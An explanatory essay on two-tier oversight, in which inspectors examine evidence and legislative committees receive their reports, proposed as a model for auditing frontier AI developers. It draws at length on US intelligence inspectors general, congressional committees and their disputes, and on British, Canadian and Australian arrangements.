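# Access and Reporting Structures for Auditors of Frontier AI Developers

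## What is a two-tier audit, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A two-tier audit is a way of overseeing an organisation that cannot open its records to everyone. One body, the inspector, examines the underlying evidence inside the organisation. A second body, usually a committee of legislators, receives the inspector's reports and answers to voters for how it acts on them. Governments use versions of this arrangement for intelligence agencies, nuclear plants and banks. It could also be used to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

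Frontier AI developers make claims about safety that few outsiders can check. A developer may say that it tested how useful a model would be to attackers, or that the model would be very hard to steal. Users, insurers and legislators all have an interest in whether such claims are true. Yet *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of these companies, finds that most outside assessment still relies on public information and publicly available products. It notes that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

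### Why outsiders cannot simply read the evidence

Most of the evidence that would settle such questions is inside the company. A developer may run a dangerous system only internally, or offer selected customers a version with fewer guardrails, and testing the public product will reveal little about either. Training records show how the developer built a model and how much computing power it used. Security records show who could steal the model or tamper with it. Minutes and sign-offs show whether the safety staff had a real say. This matters because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, launch deadlines pressure safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early.

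Some of this material is confidential for good reasons, of which security is probably the most important. A full account of how a safeguard works helps people defeat it, and a full account of the defences around a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) would help people steal them. Developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A second reason is trade secrecy, since a rival could copy a training method after reading about it. A third is privacy, since an auditor checking whether a developer catches misuse may need to read what users typed into the system, and those users did not write it for an auditor or a parliament to read.

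But a company can use the same reasons to withhold an embarrassing fact as easily as a dangerous one. A reader who sees only the published version cannot tell whether the company removed a paragraph to protect the public or to protect itself. Somebody has to see the original and confirm that the deletion was justified. Even full publication would not solve the whole problem, because much of the material takes expert judgment to interpret.

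### Evaluation, verification, audit and inspection

Brundage and colleagues distinguish three terms for outside scrutiny that people use interchangeably. *Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. *Evaluation* is broader and covers any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, such as testing whether a model can break into a computer network. An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, meant to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. A single audit will normally contain both verification and evaluation. Audits differ in how much confidence they can support, which Brundage and colleagues grade on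 a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

An *inspector* has a legal right to enter, question staff and see records, even if the inspected body objects. An auditor may have no such right and may be present only because the company agreed.

At present, AI developers typically give outsiders access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts. The public rarely sees the terms, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A developer can decline an evaluator's request for a document, and the evaluator has to consider whether a harsh report will mean it is not invited back. With a statutory right of access, the company cannot end the right by letting an agreement lapse, and a refusal breaks the law.

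Statutory access is not always deeper than contractual access. A generous contract could let an evaluator work among the developer's staff for months, while a narrow statute might entitle an official to only a few categories of documents. How much someone may see is a separate question from who can block their access, and a good oversight system needs a satisfactory answer to both.

### The chain from developer to public

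In a two-tier system, information about safety passes through four sets of hands, and some of it can drop out at each stage.

The developer holds all the evidence and creates most of it. Its managers can order any test and demand any document, and they decide what to record and which version of a model an outsider receives. The first gaps in the evidence therefore appear before an inspector arrives, when nobody runs a test or records the reason for a decision. Records also go out of date because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's conclusion may be accurate at first but misleading within days or weeks.

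**The inspector** sees whatever the right of access covers, which for a thorough audit could include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. An inspector with statutory powers can compel the company to provide these. In some sectors the inspector can also order a company to fix a fault, but often a separate regulator holds that power. A company can also deceive an inspector. Only the highest of the four proposed assurance levels would rule out significant deception, and Brundage and colleagues consider that level not yet feasible, so for now any auditor takes part of the company's account on trust.

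More information is lost when the inspector condenses months of evidence into a report of some tens of pages and removes secret material. The company can usually comment first. Its comments may fairly correct factual errors, but they may also distort the conclusions, and readers of the final report will have trouble telling which happened. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while other outsiders could receive a summary or a redacted version. A legislative committee that wanted the full report would need a rule naming it as a recipient.

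**The committee** sees the report, perhaps with a confidential annex, and can press for more. It can hold hearings, open an investigation, and propose legislation, but it generally cannot run the body it oversees. For example, US intelligence law, as published on govinfo, the government's document service, requires the president to ensure that the congressional intelligence committees learn promptly of any illegal intelligence activity, but that part of the law does not require their approval before a significant new intelligence activity begins.

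Secrecy also limits what committee members can do with their knowledge. Ross (2018), who was a senior national security adviser in the Senate, describes in *At a Crossroads, Part II* how Congress writes most of its detailed instructions to the intelligence agencies into a classified annex to an annual bill. The great majority of members never see the annex, so a small group has to ask the right questions on behalf of everyone else.

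**The public** sees only what the others choose or are obliged to publish. It can't order anything directly, but it can vote, complain and withdraw its custom. Legislators have long regarded informing the public as part of their job. The Congressional Research Service (2014) cites Woodrow Wilson's view, from 1885, that this task should rank even above making laws. Neglecting it can have serious consequences. After Edward Snowden leaked details of American electronic surveillance, public opposition forced the government to end collection activities that Congress had lawfully authorised and, in Ross's judgment, carefully scrutinised. Because any such scrutiny took place in secret, the public had no way of knowing about it.

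### Police patrols and fire alarms

The standard terms for how a committee at the far end of this chain might spend its time come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which distinguishes "police-patrol" from "fire-alarm" oversight. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) reproduces the definitions. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, hoping to find and remedy violations of its goals and, by looking, to discourage others. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules, procedures and informal practices that let citizens and organised groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violations and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

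Later writers often use "fire alarm" more loosely. *Congressional Oversight* (Kamarck 2016) uses it to mean the hearings that follow when something has gone badly wrong and reached the headlines. The original idea also requires someone to set up ways of reporting problems beforehand, and someone close enough to notice them.

Legislators have good reasons to like alarms. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, notes that alarms save search time, bring up problems that constituents demonstrably care about, and let politicians take credit for repairs. Patrols may find faults that no voter cares about. Scholars have disagreed about how much Congress neglects patrols. Johnson reports research by the political scientist Joel Aberbach suggesting that active searching had become the more common style in domestic policy by the 1980s. Kamarck, writing a quarter of a century later, finds hardly any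 patrolling left, and cites a fall in House oversight hearings from 782 in the first half of 1983 to 287 in the first half of 1997. Both findings could be right for their own periods, though a count of hearings does not separate patrols from alarms.

Secrecy upsets this division of labour. Ordinary American agencies must give notice of planned rules, invite comments and deal openly with the evidence, and McCubbins argues that these duties allow outsiders to raise an alarm. Few outsiders can do this for a secret agency. Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* shows that of 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 1,101 dealt with foreign policy of any kind, let alone intelligence, and that classification weakens even the equipment manufacturers, who can lobby openly for a fighter plane but not for a spy satellite. Frontier AI falls between these two cases.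 Anyone can probe a released chatbot and complain about what it does, but hardly anyone outside the company can notice that an unreleased model misbehaved or that a door to the servers stood open.

If outsiders cannot see signs of trouble in an organization, someone has to look for them from inside, and a committee with a handful of staff is badly placed to do so. In the United States, much of this work falls to inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication*, a short piece on the effects of the 1978 act that established them, notes that they have far more staff and resources for policing the bureaucracy than congressional committees do. It argues from statistical models that their creation substantially reduced Congress's own investigative workload.

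A two-tier system therefore uses both styles. The inspector patrols, and a report of something serious works as an alarm for the committee, as does a complaint from an employee who knows where to send it. Legislators can also direct inspectors to investigate. Spaulding (2008) describes how Congress passed a new surveillance law before its members fully understood what the government had been doing. One senator complained that Congress was "buying a pig in a poke." The law required several inspectors general to spend the following year finding out what had happened, so Congress was using them to get facts it had failed to obtain for itself.

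McCubbins's argument suggests that this can be delegation rather than abdication. Legislators need not master the technical details, he argues, as long as they can collect and compare enough information to infer whether an agency is serving their goals; the hard part is judging whether the information is accurate. A committee that relies on an inspector has to judge the inspector as well. The president appoints the inspectors general of federal agencies and can remove them. A private auditor of an AI developer may depend on the developer for its fees, which is why Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties and for waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit.

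### What committees may see and what they do see

Some committees, not only inspectors, have a legal right to far more than summaries. American intelligence agencies must keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant failures, and must furnish "any information or material" on those activities. The provision, also available on govinfo, opens with a qualification for exceptionally sensitive matters. When these committees rely on summaries, it is mostly for reasons other than the law.

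Overseers sometimes preferred not to know what the intelligence agencies were doing. Congress generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves before the Senate and House set up their intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. Johnson recounts that in 1973, when the head of the CIA tried to give Senator John Stennis a full account of operations abroad, Stennis told him to go ahead, "but I don't want to know!"

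The executive can also limit access in practice. Ross reports that the executive often decided on its own whether to brief the full committees or only the "Gang of Eight", the senior members of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee, and that it sometimes admitted members but not their staff. No clear rules governed these choices, and the committees had to negotiate for material with the agencies they were overseeing.

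Staffing also limits the committees' oversight. Different aides held clearance for different programmes, so often fewer than ten could work on any one issue. In 2018 the committees had about as many staff as in 1987, although five new intelligence agencies had appeared since then. Members are also short of time. Zegart cites Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, who thought that learning the basics usually took up half of a member's eight-year term on it.

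A legislature that gave itself a broad right to AI developers' records could likewise have a legal claim to everything and nobody free to read it. Ross's proposals for the intelligence committees include more staff, among them permanent investigators, and a standard access procedure under which the committees, not the executive, would decide which of their staff see what.

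## How do US inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees share oversight?

The United States oversees its intelligence agencies through inspectors general and the House and Senate intelligence committees. Since 2010 the law has provided for an Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who covers programmes under the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies. Section 3033 of title 50 of the US Code sets out what this inspector may see, who can stop an inquiry, and how soon the committees must hear about it.

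### What the inspector general may see

On paper, the inspector general's access is very broad. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* lets the inspector general speak to any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors, and grants "direct access to all records" that relate to the office's work. An agency cannot refuse merely because the material is highly classified or compartmented, meaning that even people with top clearances need specific permission to see it. The inspector general may also enter an agency's premises after giving reasonable notice and coordinating with the agency's own inspector.

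The means of enforcing this access are weaker. The inspector general can subpoena documents from private companies and individuals, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena, but the inspector general cannot subpoena government agencies. If an agency employee refuses to cooperate, the inspector general depends on the Director of National Intelligence, whose programmes are under inspection, to take action or recommend that another official do so. That action can include dismissal.

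The inspector general reports to the Director, who supervises the office. The President appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent, and only the President can remove one. The Director may forbid or halt an inquiry if this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. The CIA's inspector general has worked under a similar arrangement. An older text of that office's statute, OpenJurist's *50 USC 403q*, gives the CIA Director general supervision of the inspector general and a veto over inquiries.

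However, a Director who uses the veto to stop an inquiry must, within seven days, send the committees a statement of reasons and tell the inspector general that it has been sent. The inspector general also receives a copy, as far as the protection of sources and methods permits, and may send the committees comments on it.

### When the committees must hear

Most of the inspector general's reports reach the committees through the Director. The main deadlines in section 3033 are as follows.

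| Event | Who tells the committees | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The Director stops an inquiry | Director | 7 days |
| The inspector general submits a half-yearly report | Director | 30 days after receiving it |
| The inspector general reports a serious or flagrant problem | Director | 7 days after receiving the report |
| The inspector general cannot settle a dispute with the Director, or cannot obtain significant documents | Inspector general | Immediately |
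| An inquiry focuses on a senior official | Inspector general | Immediately |
| The inspector general finds an employee's "urgent concern" credible | Director | 7 days after receiving it |
| The President decides to remove the inspector general | President | 30 days before the removal |

The half-yearly reports are due by 31 October and 30 April. They must list every investigation, inspection, audit and review, describe significant problems, and state whether agencies have acted on earlier recommendations. The inspector general must also certify whether the office had full and direct access to all the information it needed. Without that certification, a committee could not tell whether an agency had no problems or had withheld information about them. The Director may attach comments when passing a report on, but the section does not mention any power to change the text.

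On some subjects the inspector general reports directly to the congressional intelligence committees, without going through the Director. These include an unresolved dispute between the two of them, an inquiry into a current or former senior official, a possible crime by such an official that requires a report to the Justice Department, and documents that the inspector general cannot get after trying every alternative. A Director would be most tempted to delay reports on these subjects.

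The inspector general must keep the Director informed of "problems and deficiencies", but the committees only of "significant" ones. Someone has to decide which ones are significant, so the committees hear about only some problems even when everyone obeys the law.

Employees and contractors can use the "urgent concern" procedure to tell Congress about serious abuses or violations of law in an intelligence activity, false statements to Congress, wilful withholding from Congress, and reprisals against people who report such things. It does not cover differences of opinion about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. Under an amendment of December 2024, which appears in PolicyRisk's *§3033 Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, this period begins when the employee confirms an intention to tell Congress, rather than when the complaint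 arrives. A credible complaint then goes to the Director, who has seven days to forward it to Congress.

If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may still take it to the committees, but must first notify the Director and obtain directions on how to contact the committees securely. The statute sets no deadline for giving those directions, which caused problems in 2025. It also bars courts from reviewing what the Director or the inspector general does under the procedure.

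### The committees' own claim and the Gang of Eight

The President must keep the committees "fully and currently informed" whether or not an inspector general has looked into a matter, so they do not depend entirely on inspectors general. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* add that nothing in the same chapter permits anyone to withhold information from the committees on the ground that sharing it with them would be unauthorised. But the next duty to inform, in the Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, applies only so far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, so each side in a dispute can quote the statute. The two provisions fit together best if "due regard" governs how an agency informs the committees and how many people are present, rather than whether it informs them.

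Congress has also tried to stop agencies from hiding an activity inside a new compartment. Under a 2022 provision, an agency may not set up a controlled access programme, a specially restricted intelligence programme, until it has notified congressional leaders and the relevant committees. Since December 2024, it also may not spend money on a new one until it has notified them.

Stricter secrecy rules apply to covert actions, which are operations to influence conditions abroad in which the United States intends to hide its role. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the President to approve each one in a written "finding" and normally to report it to both committees before the operation begins. The finding must name every department and agency that will participate significantly, and agencies must later report significant changes and failures (Congressional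 Research Service, 2019).

If the President determines that extraordinary circumstances make it essential to limit access to a covert action finding, the President may report it to only the Gang of Eight, a small group of senior members from both parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this option to legislation of 1980. In 2010 Congress made it harder to restrict access indefinitely. The President must now give the eight members written reasons, and must tell the other committee members that a restricted briefing took place and give them a general description of the finding. After 180 days, the President must either open the finding to all committee members or submit new reasons for keeping it closed.

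The other members therefore know at least that something exists and can press for more information. A President can still skip advance notice, provided that the committees learn of the action "in a timely fashion", a phrase that sets no fixed deadline. By statute, the Gang of Eight procedure applies only to covert action, but, as Ross described, the executive has used restricted briefings more widely.

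### The review that most senators could not read

In May 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, completed a review of the agency's secret detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. He found that interrogators had used unauthorised methods. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee had access to the review early on, but the other members reportedly could not read it until September 2006, when President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. A committee can do very little with a critical report that only a couple of senators may read, because those senators cannot hold a hearing on it or ask colleagues and staff who might know whether its conclusions are sound.

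In 2009 the Senate committee began its own study, and its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA cables, emails and other records. The committee published a summary in December 2014. In written testimony to the House committee, Christopher Fox, the current Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, recalls the staff's main conclusions that certain techniques were ineffective and abusive, and that officials had misrepresented them to policymakers and Congress (Fox, 2026, *Statement for the Record*).

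The study also concluded that the CIA had not told Helgerson's office about the programme until after a detainee had died. It found that CIA personnel then gave his investigators inaccurate information, including about how effective the interrogations were, and that some of it ended up in the inspector general's 2004 review. The CIA disputed much of this. It admitted serious failures in running the programme but denied that it had systematically misled its overseers. The committee's Republican minority also objected to the study's conclusions.

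Even if one accepts only part of the study, it would have been a mistake for the committee to rely solely on the inspector general's report, because a reader could not have discovered from it that the agency had misled its author. The committee could discover this because it obtained the underlying records, but that took years and led to a bitter dispute, with allegations that CIA personnel had improperly accessed the committee's computers. No committee could check every inspector general's report this way. It could perhaps check a few, and an agency that did not know which ones would have more reason to be truthful.

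### What "all records" meant in 2015

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, access to all the department's records. But in July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, concluded that there were exceptions. The Intercept reported that these covered grand jury evidence, wiretap records and credit reports, which other statutes protected. Department lawyers would decide whether the inspector general had a good enough reason to see them. The FBI listed ten more types of information that it might withhold.

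The opinion was defensible because Congress had written special confidentiality rules for unusually sensitive material, and a court might well hesitate to read one general phrase as overriding them all. But it let the inspected department screen the evidence before its inspector saw it. Horowitz told a Senate hearing that August that his office had received redacted records just the day before, for a review of the FBI's use of a telephone surveillance law. The senators questioning him had taken a strong interest in that review, so the redactions left the committee less well informed too.

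Congress responded in December 2016 with the Inspector General Empowerment Act. Under the Act, other laws, including confidentiality laws, can no longer limit what inspectors general may see unless they expressly mention inspectors general and set such a limit. Section 3033, which governs the Intelligence Community's inspector general, has a narrower safeguard. Classification cannot "in and of itself" justify a refusal, but an agency can still look for an additional reason.

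### The complaint of 2019

In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about a phone call between President Donald Trump and the president of Ukraine. Michael Atkinson, then the Intelligence Community's inspector general, judged it credible and urgent, and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, on 26 August. Maguire had seven days to forward it to the committees. Instead he consulted the Justice Department, and its Office of Legal Counsel advised that he had no duty to send it, because a President's diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority.

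This reading had some basis in the statute, which at the time limited urgent concerns to intelligence activities "within the responsibility and authority" of the Director. The problem was that the executive branch had settled a doubtful question in its own favour, about a complaint against the President, and meant to withhold the complaint from the committees on that basis.

Atkinson could not send the complaint himself, but he could tell the committees about his dispute with Maguire. On 9 September he told them that a complaint existed, without disclosing its contents. The House committee issued a subpoena, public pressure grew, and the complaint reached Congress on 25 September. Atkinson's direct line to the committees had let members of Congress learn of the complaint and demand it.

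Amendments made in 2022 appear to respond to this dispute. Congress removed the words about the Director's authority, so an urgent concern can now involve any federal intelligence activity that is a matter of national security. It also gave the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. When Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020, he put him on leave for the 30-day notice period, which prevented him from doing any more work in the job. Under a third change, a President may put an inspector general on leave during that period only by determining that the inspector general poses one of a list of threats in the workplace.

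### The dismissals of January 2025

In its largest test, the notice rule did not protect inspectors general from dismissal. On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general across the government without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. Several of them sued, and in September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal district judge, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. She declined to reinstate the inspectors, reasoning that the President could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

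*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the number of dismissals had risen to nearly 20 by June 2026, and that the administration had put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates inspectors general. The notice period currently gives legislators a month to object and perhaps to ask what the inspector was working on, but it cannot stop a determined President from dismissing an inspector. An inspector who expects to be dismissed for a harsh report may also write a milder one, and a committee would find that very hard to detect.

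### Eight months to deliver one complaint

The next dispute arose from a complaint involving Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. An intelligence employee filed it on 21 May 2025, alleging that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report for political purposes, and that an intelligence agency's legal office had failed to refer a potential crime to the Justice Department. Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not establish whether they were credible. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, she concluded that the allegation about the report did not appear credible. She still could not assess the allegation about the legal office.

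The employee chose to go to Congress anyway, as the law allowed, and so needed Gabbard's directions on how to do it securely. The inspector general's office asked for them at least once a month from June, according to Bertrand (2026), *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*. In September, Gabbard's acting general counsel blamed the delay on "complexity in classification", according to The New Republic's *Tulsi Gabbard’s Whistleblower Case Just Got a Whole Lot Worse for Her*, a hostile account drawn from a letter by Fox, who became inspector general in October. When Fox raised the matter with Gabbard in December, she said nobody had told her the directions were outstanding. Meanwhile, White House lawyers were considering a claim of executive privilege.

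Gabbard approved the transfer on 30 January 2026. Within days, Fox hand-delivered the complaint to Congress, and members of the Gang of Eight and some of their staff read and returned it, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*. The inspector general's covering memo was partly redacted and gave no further details of the allegations. The employee's lawyer said he still had no directions for sharing the complaint with the rest of the two intelligence committees, although section 3033 names the committees, not the Gang of Eight, as recipients.

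Members disagreed about the complaint. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, agreed that it was not credible and called the press coverage a smear. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, remained concerned about its contents and the delay. Senator Mark Warner said the Gang of Eight had needed six months of negotiation to see the document (Associated Press, *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects*, 2026). Gabbard's office denied the allegations and attributed the delay to a long legal review of classified details and a government shutdown.

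Crawford may well be right about the complaint, but that does not excuse the delay. The law lets an employee approach the committees when the inspector general has not found a complaint credible, so that members can judge for themselves. Secure handling does not explain the eight months either, since delivery by hand took a few days once Gabbard had agreed. The delay is partly due to the statute, which puts the Director in charge of directions for delivering a complaint, even one about the Director, and sets no deadline for giving them. A fixed deadline, with another official taking over when the Director has a personal interest, would remove most of the problem.

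Fox also wrote that he would probably not have classed the complaint as an urgent concern, in which case it would never have gone to Congress. The 2022 amendment protects inspectors general from being overruled, but it also makes the committees depend heavily on one person's view of what is urgent, and two successive inspectors general took different views of the same complaint.

### The hearing of June 2026

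On 24 June 2026 the House intelligence committee held a hearing on the effectiveness of the inspector general's office. The hearing was closed, so the public can read Fox's unclassified statement but not the members' questions. The statement is mainly about the difficulty of getting information from the agencies, and it does not mention the complaint about Gabbard.

Fox told the committee that his office cannot look directly "under the hood" because the agencies control access to their own systems, staff and records. He described "delay, deter, deny" tactics that stretch an investigation from weeks to months or years. He acknowledged that Section 3033 gives him the right of access, but he considers the law "merely ornamental" without enforcement.

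Fox gave several examples. In 2021 an intelligence contractor searched the security profiles of 159 people without permission. The profiles contained personal information that a foreign spy service could use to pick recruits. Fox's office had to wait 16 months for coordination with the FBI before it could interview the contractor, and removing the contractor took another 15 months. In another case, an employee had bought illegal firearm components from a Chinese company. Investigators waited 19 months for the Justice Department to decline to prosecute, and the employee kept their job and clearance throughout.

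In a January 2026 case, Fox received an urgent concern complaint about how one agency had investigated employees of the Director's office. He asked the agency for its records, including those of its own inspector general. When one of his investigators asked whether that inspector general had any related review, the office said it knew of no "responsive documents", though it had begun a review eight days earlier. At the 14-day deadline, Fox had to rule on whether the complaint was urgent and credible without being confident that he had the evidence. A short deadline protects employees from delay, but an agency can undermine the decision by stalling for two weeks. It would help if the inspector general could tell the committees that a ruling was provisional and name the agency that had held up the evidence.

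The office is also small for its task of overseeing 18 intelligence agencies and more than 40 smaller coordination offices. In the most recent six-month period, it received 1,177 new hotline contacts, completed 11 investigations and issued five audit and inspection reports. Over five fiscal years it handled 52 urgent concern complaints, and Fox said an internal review had found systemic delays in its handling of them.

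Fox asked Congress to pass the Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act, which would give him criminal investigators with the power to compel testimony. He said that 25 other inspectors general already have such authority. Because he was arguing for more power, his testimony naturally stresses the cases that support it, and the agencies he criticised have had no public chance to reply. He was also much less critical in 2025, when he told the Senate committee in *Additional Pre-Hearing Questions for Mr. Christopher Fox* that subpoenas were rarely necessary because inspectors could usually get information by other means. If an agency refused him access, he would try to resolve the matter directly, then work with the Director's lawyers, then go to the agency's head or the Director, and only after that consider reporting to Congress. His current complaint of obstruction is more believable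 because he was a senior adviser to Gabbard at the time of those answers and might have been expected to go easy on the agencies.

More investigative power would probably shorten some of these cases, but it may not have helped with the Gabbard complaint, because the inspector general already had the document and was waiting for permission to deliver it.

### The argument over control

Successive administrations have defended their control over what inspectors general and the committees receive. Their most practical reason is to protect sources. An informant whose name leaks may be killed, and an allied government may stop sharing secrets if dozens of people in Washington learn them. Congress accepted this concern, so it included the "due regard" clause and the Gang of Eight procedure in the committees' own statutes.

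A related worry is that a secret is more likely to leak as more people know it. Fox described an unsigned, classified draft memorandum that went from the Director's office to the leadership of one agency in late 2025, spread to at least three other government bodies, and reached the press. But critics of executive control could cite the same case, because it shows that officials leak too. Congress also has a legal duty to protect what it receives, and each chamber must consult the Director when drawing up its security procedures.

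The executive's broadest argument is that the Constitution gives the President control over classified information, so Congress cannot let a subordinate official decide alone to hand over secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced that control to the President's role as commander in chief and head of the executive branch. The Justice Department raised the constitutional objection in 1998, when Congress was drafting the whistleblower procedure for intelligence employees. The argument also explains why inspectors general report to the heads of their agencies, since an official who could investigate the executive but answered only to Congress would be hard to fit into the American separation of powers.

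Critics reply that Congress has constitutional duties too, and that it cannot sensibly pass laws or vote money for the agencies if the agencies choose what it knows. They also point to a conflict of interest, because an official who controls secrets can release the ones that help and withhold the ones that hurt. In June 2026, Gabbard published documents that she claimed showed the former government scientist Anthony Fauci exerting undue influence on the agencies' inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. *Gabbard spotlights Fauci, COVID-origin questions in final act as intelligence chief* (Schmad, 2026) presents the release as her last act in office. The complaint about Gabbard herself had taken eight months to reach eight members of Congress in private. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Fox called the intelligence report behind that complaint the most sensitive his office had ever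 received in an urgent concern case. But outsiders could not tell how much of the delay was due to that sensitivity.

The executive has a strong case for deciding how secret material is transported and who may be present when someone reads it, but a much weaker one for deciding whether the committees receive an inspector's findings, particularly when the findings concern the person deciding. Courts seldom settle these disputes, so the two branches mostly negotiate. The committees' strongest leverage is funding. An agency may spend only what Congress has authorised for intelligence work, and may not fund an activity for which Congress has refused the money. The committees could use this power against an agency that obstructs its inspector, though few members would want to defend cutting off an intelligence programme over a missing document.

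## How do Britain, Canada and Australia connect their inspectors to parliament?

Britain, Canada and Australia also split the oversight of their intelligence agencies between an inspector and a group of legislators. The legislators have a weaker claim to information than the American committees do. Ministers can refuse them documents, and the law bars them from examining some or all of the agencies' operations. The inspectors can usually examine what the legislators cannot, so oversight depends heavily on whether the two may share information and whether legislators can ask an inspector to investigate a matter.

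Britain's inspector is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, and its committee of legislators is the Intelligence and Security Committee. Canada's equivalents are the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) and the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP). Australia's inspector is the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, and its legislators sit on the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS).

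| | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the inspector | Prime Minister, on the joint recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and senior judges | Cabinet, on the Prime Minister's recommendation | Governor-General, on the government's advice |
| Who appoints the legislators | Each House, from the Prime Minister's nominees | Cabinet, on the Prime Minister's recommendation | Each House, from the government's nominees |
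| What the inspector may see | Whatever the Commissioner requires for the job | Anything departments hold, except cabinet confidences | Documents, premises and testimony, by compulsion if necessary |
| What the legislators may see | Most agency information, but operations only under set conditions | Departmental information, with several exclusions | Administration and spending, but not operations |
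| Who may refuse the legislators | A Secretary of State | The responsible minister | The responsible minister |
| Who edits the inspector's public report | Prime Minister | NSIRA, after consulting departments | The responsible minister |
| Who edits the legislators' public report | Prime Minister can require exclusions | Prime Minister can order a revised version | The committee, on ministers' advice about secret material |
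| How the two exchange information | The committee may refer a matter, and the Commissioner must reply | A duty to cooperate and a limited right to share | Information sharing and briefings, which the 2025 law strengthens |

### The British committee and the Commissioner

The Commissioner is a serving or retired senior judge whose office oversees intrusive powers such as phone interception. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the Commissioner to keep the use of these powers under review "by way of audit, inspection and investigation". The Commissioner's remit includes the intelligence agencies' bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of data mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. Officials must hand over whatever documents the Commissioner needs. The office also approves the most intrusive warrants in advance, so its inspectors sometimes check how an agency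 carried out a warrant that one of the office's own judges approved.

The committee has a wider remit but less access. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, it may examine the spending, administration, policy and operations of the three main agencies: MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. Its nine members come from both Houses of Parliament. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, but they elect their own chair. In July 2020, Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling as chair, but the members chose Julian Lewis, another Conservative. The party suspended Lewis from its parliamentary group for several months.

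The committee can consider a particular operation in only three circumstances:

- The committee and the Prime Minister both accept that the operation is over and is of significant national interest.
- The Prime Minister asks the committee to consider it.
- The committee confines itself to information that the agencies or departments provide voluntarily.

An agency head cannot refuse the committee's requests without a minister's backing, and for most information must either arrange disclosure or tell the committee that a Secretary of State has decided against it. The minister can refuse on two grounds. The first is that the material is sensitive and national security requires withholding it even from this committee. The second is that the minister would properly withhold the material from an ordinary select committee of the House of Commons, for reasons that need not be limited to national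 security. The second ground is hard to justify, because Parliament created this committee, and bound it by the Official Secrets Act, so that it could see more than ordinary committees do.

The Intelligence and Security Committee's latest annual report notes that the Commissioner's office and the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, also see secret material regularly, within their own specific functions. In the committee's *Press Notice* (2025) on the report, its chairman, Lord Beamish, makes the stronger claim that the committee is the only body that can scrutinise the UK intelligence community. The Commissioner can establish whether an agency used a power lawfully, but would not normally assess the merits of the government's policy on China, as the committee did over four years.

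### The power to refer

The committee can refer a matter to the Commissioner for investigation, inspection or audit. This power came out of the debates on the 2016 Act, after Dominic Grieve, then the committee's chair, pressed the government on it. Parallel Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Bill Debate* (2016) records Earl Howe, a defence minister, telling the Lords that the government had agreed to referrals but that any investigation would be "entirely at the discretion" of the Commissioner. The final Act leaves the decision to the Commissioner, who must tell the committee what was decided. The provision took effect in September 2017.

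A referral is most useful when the committee lacks the power to investigate something itself. Members who hear something worrying about a live operation usually cannot examine it, but they can refer it to a judge who can. The Commissioner has discretion over whether to investigate because a judge who had to investigate whatever politicians demanded could end up working for one party against another.

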